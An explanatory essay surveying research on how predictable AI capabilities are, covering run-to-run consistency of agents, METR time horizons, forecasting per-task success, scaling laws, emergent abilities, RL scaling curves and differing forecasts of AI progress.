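METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, has published many such repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. By this measure, most agents are more like the one that always solves the same eight tasks, and the outcome depends more on the task than on chance differences between runs. Many of the sets probably involve tasks that were much too easy or much too hard for the model, which would raise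 the figure.

According to another analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the length of task that a model can complete half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if the model has to succeed in all four of four runs. A model that completes two-hour tasks half the time would meet this stricter requirement half the time only on tasks of about 50 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant throughout each task, the factor would be four, so the smaller factor suggests that the risk grows as a task goes on. Zhao's own estimates for the strongest models mostly suggest the same. In the newer of METR's two data sets, however, the evidence for this disappears if one includes only tasks that METR timed people doing, and not those whose length it estimated.

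All these calculations assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a small version of this assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model starts with a single digit, and at each step it multiplies the current result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, worked through 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48 steps to do.

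In a later experiment, Zhao varied the length of the lists and the number of steps separately to find the cause of the loss. For Qwen3-8B, most of it came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps made little difference by itself. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps. Longer lists caused about half of that drop, and asking for more steps caused roughly a third.

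An agent's record on short tasks may therefore overstate how well it will begin a long one. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct 24th value, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. Splitting a task this way requires a person or program to check the value in the middle. These results come from arithmetic on two small models, and nobody knows yet whether agents that use tools for hours also do worse on the early parts of their tasks.

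### Where the randomness comes from

The most obvious source of variation between runs is sampling, which the Princeton team could not switch off for the reasoning models. Rounding is another source, and it alone produced the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman. These differences matter more for agents than for chatbots. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable answers to a question, but as search terms they bring up different pages, and what the agent does next depends on what it reads.

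The agent's environment also changes. Websites change from day to day, and the simulated customers in τ-bench can word their replies differently. Timing can matter too. An agent on OSWorld normally waits two or three seconds between an action and the next picture of the screen. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this wait to a few thousandths of a second, GPT-6 Astra sometimes received a picture taken before the program had responded. In one run it opened a "Save As" window, received a picture that didn't show the window, and requested another picture 5.8 seconds later. The shorter wait raised the model's average time per task from 89.5 to 99 seconds.

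Grading did not add to the variation between runs on Agents' Last Exam, though it could elsewhere, particularly where another model does the marking. Sediqin and colleagues ran each task's grading program five times on the same output and got the same verdict every time for all 108 tasks. They also excluded runs that had failed for outside reasons, such as a crashed server. The changes they found must therefore have arisen while the agent was working, from its own choices or from what it encountered. For example, a web page that had changed since the last run could lead the agent to act differently, even if the model's calculations were perfectly repeatable.

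## Telling in advance which tasks a model will get right

An agent that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten is consistent, but its users benefit only if they know which eight. They can check the agent's record for tasks it has already tried, but for a new task, someone has to estimate the chance of success beforehand.

A model's average score is little help in predicting which tasks it will get right. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of the problems in a set from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure doesn't give the model's chance of solving any particular problem, even one that is obviously very easy or very hard.

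AUROC is the usual measure of how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who gives every AIME problem a 79.8% chance scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

Predicting which tasks a model will get right is useful even if the model often fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a team that wants to use language models to clean data. If the team can tell beforehand which tasks the model is likely to get right, it can use the model for those and do the rest another way.

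### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

People judge each other's abilities from very little evidence. If someone can answer university physics questions, we assume they can also do primary-school arithmetic, and we are nearly always right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such judgements about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected nearly 19,000 judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

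For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, a small language model could predict the changes to some extent. Vafa and colleagues used such predictions to work out which questions people would give to different models. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes mattered little, but could do worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers made people overconfident.

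They explain how this can happen with two imaginary models. The first can do all arithmetic and nothing else. The second can do all arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. If a third of the questions are on each subject, it gets 67% right. The user trusts the first model only with arithmetic, so it correctly answers 100% of the questions it is given.

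In the same year, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in Nature. They reported that larger models improved on hard questions but still failed at some that people find easy. The larger models also declined fewer questions, giving plausible wrong answers instead.

Both studies are about models from before reasoning models became common. Many of the mistakes they describe are now rare, but the mismatch with human difficulty remains. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings, on about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on how well school students had done. They also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the model's chance of success from the numbers inside the network after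 it has processed the question but before it writes anything.

The correlation between the probe's estimate of a problem's difficulty for the model and its difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high setting. Some of this fall was inevitable, because a model that solves nearly every problem leaves few failures to correlate, and the team had only five of the model's attempts at each problem. The model also wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it solved them reliably. Long reasoning may therefore show only that people would find the problem hard.

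Subject matter doesn't reliably predict whether a model will get a task right either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied widely between tasks built from the same data. A model that can guess people's incomes from their other survey answers may be bad at guessing how they vote.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

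Zhou and colleagues replaced human difficulty with a more detailed description of each question. They wrote 18 rating scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. They separately scored how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

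For example, in a well-known test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, one has to understand that she has a false belief. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

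The team then measured models' abilities on the same scales. To measure knowledge of natural science, they took the questions on which no other rating was higher than the one for that knowledge, and plotted how often a model succeeded at each level. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. Unlike an average score, this number stays the same if someone adds harder questions. Llama got 62% of these questions right. If the team had repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, it would have got less than 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

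This allows a rough forecast, since a model with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a question that demands a 4. For better forecasts, the team trained a small program for each model to learn from the model's past results how all 19 numbers relate to success. Training took about four seconds on a laptop processor. The team compared this method with a language model fine-tuned to predict success directly from the text of the question. The fine-tuning took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

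On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings and the fine-tuned model did equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.84. On tasks that were not in the training data, the ratings scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.75 and the fine-tuned model 0.69. The probabilities from the ratings were fairly accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that, in a quarter of pairs of one success and one failure, the forecaster gives the failure the higher chance of success.

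### Are reasoning models harder to predict?

Reasoning models differ from the rest in a way the averages don't show. The table gives the results for six of the fifteen models. The two Qwen models learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model | Reasoning model | Questions right | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
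| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | No | 46% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | Yes | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | Yes | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Reasoning models were almost as easy to predict as the others on familiar tasks, but clearly harder on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very difficult questions, which makes it hard to learn where the best models fail. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest reasoning model in the table failed 44% of the questions and was still the hardest to predict. However, the reasoning models also differ from the others in who made them and how, so reasoning may not be the cause.

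Lugoloobi and colleagues changed only the reasoning setting of one model, which makes the comparison cleaner. On mathematics, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 at the high setting, recovering much of the loss, so the information was still there but harder to extract. On programming tasks, the setting made little difference.

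These results support Sutskever's claim in one sense, since more reasoning made it harder to tell which mathematics problems the model would fail. But the model also failed fewer of them, 8.0% instead of 13.4%. A forecaster who predicted the model's average success rate for every problem would have a mean squared error of 0.116 at the low reasoning setting and 0.074 at the high one. A better forecaster would have to cut the error at the low setting by more than a third to match 0.074, which is probably too much to expect with an AUROC of 0.78. So more reasoning seems to have made the results as a whole easier to predict.

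### A model of uneven ability

The economist Joshua Gans has proposed a mathematical model of why ability is so uneven, or "jagged", and of what reasoning does to it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points, like the pylons of a bridge, and has to fill in the answers between them. If the correct answers wander at random along the line, the variance of the AI's error on a task is

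v = ab / (a + b)

where a and b are the distances to the nearest pylon on each side. The error is small near a pylon and largest in the middle of a long span.

If half of a bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average length they experience is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts every span once would therefore make the bridge look safer than it feels. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but people still spend 80% of the journey on the longer ones. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures continue even as benchmark scores improve.

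He treats reasoning as a second, noisy estimate of the answer. If the noise has variance n and the AI combines the two estimates in the best way, then

remaining variance = vn / (v + n)

Let n be 1, and consider a task in the middle of each of three spans.

| Length of span | Variance without reasoning | Variance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.95 |

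Reasoning helps most where the AI knew least. The variance on the longest span is 40 times that on the shortest without reasoning, but less than three times with it. In Gans's formula, n is strictly a ceiling, since the remaining variance is always below it. Gans calls n a floor because, on the hardest tasks, reasoning of a given quality always leaves a variance close to n. Reducing the variance on the longest span much below 1 would take better reasoning or another pylon.

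If reasoning does even out the risk like this, the remaining failures will be spread over many kinds of task and will be harder to predict from a task's description. This could explain why reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks, though nobody has tested that explanation.

The model assumes that errors in reasoning are unrelated to what the AI already believed. This is doubtful, because an AI with a false belief about chemistry may well reason its way back to the same wrong answer. The model also implies that reasoning never makes answers less accurate on average, but Gema and colleagues found tasks on which it did. Gans also considers the alternative that reasoning reduces the variance by the same proportion everywhere, which would leave ability as jagged as before.

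### Asking the model how confident it is

People who know in advance which tasks a model will get right can use it for those and avoid the others. The obvious way to find out is to ask the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones. Newer Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction than older ones, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

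The researchers had to switch reasoning off for this test, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving an estimate. So the results don't show how well a reasoning model can predict its own success. Anyone who wants a forecast from such a model faces the same problem, since the model may do most of the task while estimating its chances carefully.

General questions about skill work less well than questions about a particular case. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that a model's rating of its own ability at a described task was a comparatively poor guide to its results. But when models gave probabilities for individual cases, they were more accurate on the ones where the probability was close to 0 or 1. A user could therefore accept those answers and check the rest, even though the probabilities themselves were usually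 badly calibrated. (For agents, as the Princeton tests found, better calibration did not always mean better separation of successes from failures.)

A model can also show its uncertainty by declining to answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and any guesses at the other 40 are wrong. If the first model guesses at 20 of those 40 and the second at only two, then 20 of the first model's 80 answers are wrong, compared with two of the second's 62. Both models know the same amount, but a user can rely on almost all of the second one's answers. Declining loses no correct answers in this example because all the guesses are wrong, but a model that is too cautious may also decline questions it would have got right.

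### Reading the model's explanations

A model's explanation of one answer might also help predict its other answers. If a bank clerk turns down a loan and says that the applicant's income was too low, the applicant can work out what would happen with a higher income. Researchers test this in language models by showing an observer a model's answer to one question, with and without its explanation, and asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a similar question.

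Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions were mostly predictions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the second question changed at most two facts about the person. The observers were five other language models. The researchers measured the benefit as

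gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 80% to 86%, it closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. Explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, depending on the model. Part of the gap cannot be closed because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have closed 78% of the gap, while the model's explanations closed 36%.

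The model's own explanations were slightly more useful than those from another model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. More reasoning added little, and the conclusions were similar when observers saw the model's written reasoning instead of its explanation.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. On such dilemmas, the explanations closed only 6% of the gap on average, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

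Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether people and language models predict a model's answers better after seeing its explanations. They used yes-or-no questions and older models such as GPT-4. Explanations helped both people and language models. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without them. Some of the gain probably came from observers being more willing to guess, because the weaker model started below 50% on at least some of the questions, and random guessing would score about 50%. Step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a justification written after the answer.

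The results are worse for mistakes and odd behaviour, which people would most like to foresee. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied such behaviour in response to open-ended requests, and what changes to the request would have prevented it. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five observers, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

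## Forecasting the abilities of future models

Task ratings and probes can forecast a model's successes only because the model already exists and has a record. Developers have to decide whether to spend a great deal of money on a new model before it has one. They can predict the model's loss, which measures its average error in predicting text, quite accurately, but they can infer little from it about what the model will be able to do.

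### What a scaling law predicts

The number is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. For each word it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for" has a loss of 0.82 on that word if the text does continue with "all". A scaling law is a formula for how the average loss falls as models grow and train on more text. A common form is

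loss = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and researchers fit the other letters to results from small models. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula also gives the lowest loss that a given budget can buy.

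*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) called it paradoxical that models had a predictable loss but unpredictable abilities. It argued that the predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what will happen when they release them.

The paradox mostly comes from averaging. Suppose one word in a million in the training text is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives these answers a probability of 99% instead of 1%. The larger model is nearly perfect at arithmetic, where the smaller one almost always failed, but its average loss is lower by less than 0.000005. That difference is too small to see in the loss curve, so no one could predict the improvement from the curve.

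### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' results, because those results show no upward trend.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence might be a "mirage" produced by how researchers score the models. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and has the same chance of success on each step.

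| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

If successive models steadily improve their success rate on each step from 0.80 to 0.99, their scores on the whole task rise from near zero to very high. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 1% chance of success will probably fail all of its first 20 attempts. Someone who had scored the steps separately would have expected the improvement.

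This explains many sudden jumps, but it is of limited use to forecasters. Suppose they predict from the smooth trend that the next model will get each step right with probability 0.97, give or take 0.02. Even with a forecast this precise, the chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 36% to 82%. Forecasters also need to know what the steps are, which is easy for long multiplication and much harder for, say, finding a security flaw.

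Reasoning can make the jump steeper. If a model gets 10% of steps wrong but learns to correct half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its success rate on a 20-step task roughly triples, from 12% to 36%.

Some jumps have causes other than the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network can't solve at all unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim, but the result concerns one artificial problem, and large language models have had plenty of layers for years.

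A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found that smoother scoring removes some of the jumps but not all. Researchers who train the same network several times from different random starting points sometimes get two distinct groups, one that has the ability and one that doesn't. The average over many networks can then rise gradually even though each network either has the ability or lacks it. A developer who trains only one very large model gets one of these two outcomes rather than the average.

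### Is training for reasoning as predictable?

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, and until recently nobody had a comparable formula for that stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model gets right, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the computing used so far. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. R forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of C.

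The table shows two hypothetical ways of training the same model, both with R₀ = 0.2 and B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The second has a ceiling of 0.5 but reaches half its gain after only 200 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
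| 9,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

A team that stopped after 1,000 hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which the method that looked better at first did worse in the long run. They argue that teams can avoid this mistake by fitting the curve early.

They tested the formula on a model with 8 billion weights, using mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The model's actual results followed the prediction closely. A much larger model also followed the prediction closely when they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000.

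The ceiling depended on seemingly minor details. The software that wrote the solutions and the software that adjusted the weights rounded numbers differently, so they computed slightly different probabilities for each word. Calculating the last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The formula can therefore forecast the rest of a stable run, but it can't predict a new method's ceiling before the method is tried.

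A doubling is also a fairly short extrapolation, especially if the curve has already begun to flatten. By contrast, developers use pretraining laws to extrapolate from small models to far larger ones. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment mostly shows that progress on one kind of problem is predictable.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) retested the formula and compared it with a simpler one, in which performance rises by the same amount each time computing doubles. Both fitted the existing results almost perfectly. Predictions of performance with twice as much computing were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

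Both formulas fit well but give different forecasts, which is a bit worrying. One levels off at a ceiling, while the other keeps rising and would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. The paper notes that the levelling off usually comes only after more training than most researchers can afford. The early part of a run may therefore reveal little about where the ceiling is, which makes Khatri and colleagues' advice about choosing methods early harder to follow.

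Both formulas also describe an average. Yue and colleagues found that average accuracy could rise during training while the share of problems a model solved at least once fell. Even a perfect forecast of the average would not have shown this decline.

### The length of tasks that models can do

The most widely quoted trend in AI abilities comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and that models usually finish several times faster than people.

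In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR's Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used more tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In November, after METR had added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is about twice as fast as the original trend but no faster than the 89-day estimate, so most of the speedup had already happened by January.

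The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. If METR had overestimated how long people need by a factor of two on every task, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while one plausible kind of error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The main exception would be if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too.

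The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was about 20% shorter on the new tasks.

AI time horizons can also double at a steady rate while models' abilities improve unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models may have seemed to improve faster than they did while their time horizons were below about 30 minutes.

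The latest models are the hardest to measure, because few test tasks are too difficult for them. METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its January set of tasks. That set had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Harder tasks have helped, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates too.

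### What the trend leaves out

A model's time horizon is of little use for predicting whether it will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when it came out. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had forecast the horizon exactly would still not have known which of these tasks GPT-5 would complete reliably.

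The horizon is even less informative about other kinds of work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

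Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A large gap is not surprising, because real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If so, forecasters cannot correct for it by dividing by a fixed number, and the trend on METR's tasks is a poor guide even to how fast these lengths are changing in real work.

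### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In a 2025 talk at MIT, *CBMM's Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, the speaker extrapolated the seven-month doubling and predicted that in early 2027 a model would complete tasks that take a full day's work, with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on this measure in February 2026, roughly a year earlier than predicted.

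Other forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat but not much faster than the historical rate.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more detailed forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Her median for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the answer depends heavily on which part of the trend one extends.

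| Part of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

All three rows assume steady exponential growth and use METR's data. When Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, Cotra decided that 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. Faisal reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. This is near the top of the range Cotra had first thought likely, and closer to the 24 hours she had abandoned than to 100. The November set includes much longer tasks, so she may still prove right about the old ones, but she seems to have revised too far in response to a single new model, even though she is a careful forecaster.

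Whether a forecast was too fast or too slow can also depend on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. That August, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) pointed out that models were already behind the scenario. They scored 75% on a software benchmark, and the scenario had them reaching 85% by the end of the month. By November 2026, METR had estimated that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026) put this several months ahead of the scenario in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Yet Naam found that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

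METR's estimate for Anthropic is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't examine most of the reasons for the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### The same evidence, different forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and barely coped with school competitions in 2024, but won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad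 in 2025 and were settling famous open problems by autumn 2026.

Nobody seems to have had a trend line showing when this would happen. Patel's forecast also assumes that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, in that a system can try a huge number of ideas and check which ones work. He thinks this will matter even more in AI research, because companies mostly want methods that work and care less than mathematicians do about understanding why. This is plausible, but a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing an idea about training may take weeks on thousands of chips.

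Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. They have seen the same charts, but disagree mainly about whether AI that improves AI research would keep speeding itself up without more computing power. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than half. Existing trends cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about whether those trends will continue.

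### What reasoning models changed

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether reasoning has made progress harder to forecast. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each of four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. (Time horizons are on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a steady doubling.) Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

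The arrival of reasoning models broke the trend. A forecast that started from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have given nearly two hours by February 2026. The actual horizon was about six times as long. Progress then followed a new straight line, which suggests that reasoning models as a group can be forecast about as well as earlier models. Epoch AI cautions that other changes happened at the same time, and that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning.

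The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no break in its trend. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that models' time horizons doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was only 12 hours. WeirdML tests a fairly narrow set of skills, yet its trend is as steady as those of the broader measures. Researchers can evidently forecast a particular ability too, if several models already have some of it and it has been measured in small enough steps.

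The unpredictable abilities are mostly those on which every model so far has scored close to zero. This was already true in 2022, and reasoning models have not changed it. But progress is now faster, so models master an ability sooner after showing the first signs of it.

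## Sample efficiency and the comparison with people

The latest of these models learned from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Sutskever predicted that future systems would understand things from limited data, which means much better sample efficiency. Comparing the sample efficiency of two learners is fair only if both have reached the same level of performance.

Compute efficiency, unlike sample efficiency, concerns how much calculation a learner needs. A student who reads one article ten times has used one article's worth of data but has done ten articles' worth of reading. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case, a theoretical method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. Commenters on the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* point out that the method needs little data unless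 what it is learning is very complex, but would need infinite computing power.

A sample-efficient learner may still generalise badly. After a few examples, it can do well on similar cases but fail on unfamiliar ones. It may also be unreliable, like a pupil who learns long division from three examples but gets one sum in ten wrong.

### How many examples a rule needs

Suppose a manager wants a program to pick out complaints from customer emails. She has a list of 20 words, such as "refund" and "broken". She knows that an email is a complaint if it contains at least one of certain words on the list, but she doesn't know which words those are. Each word either counts or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. The program looks at some emails that she has already labelled and picks any rule that fits them all. A classical result in learning theory gives a number of examples,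 m, that is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

H is the set of candidate rules, and |H| is how many there are. ε is the error rate she will accept, and δ is the risk she will accept that misleading examples leave her with a rule whose error rate is above ε. For 5% error and 99% confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, so m must be at least 20 × (13.86 + 4.61), and 370 emails are enough. If she learns that ten of the words never matter, only 2¹⁰ rules remain, and 231 emails are enough.

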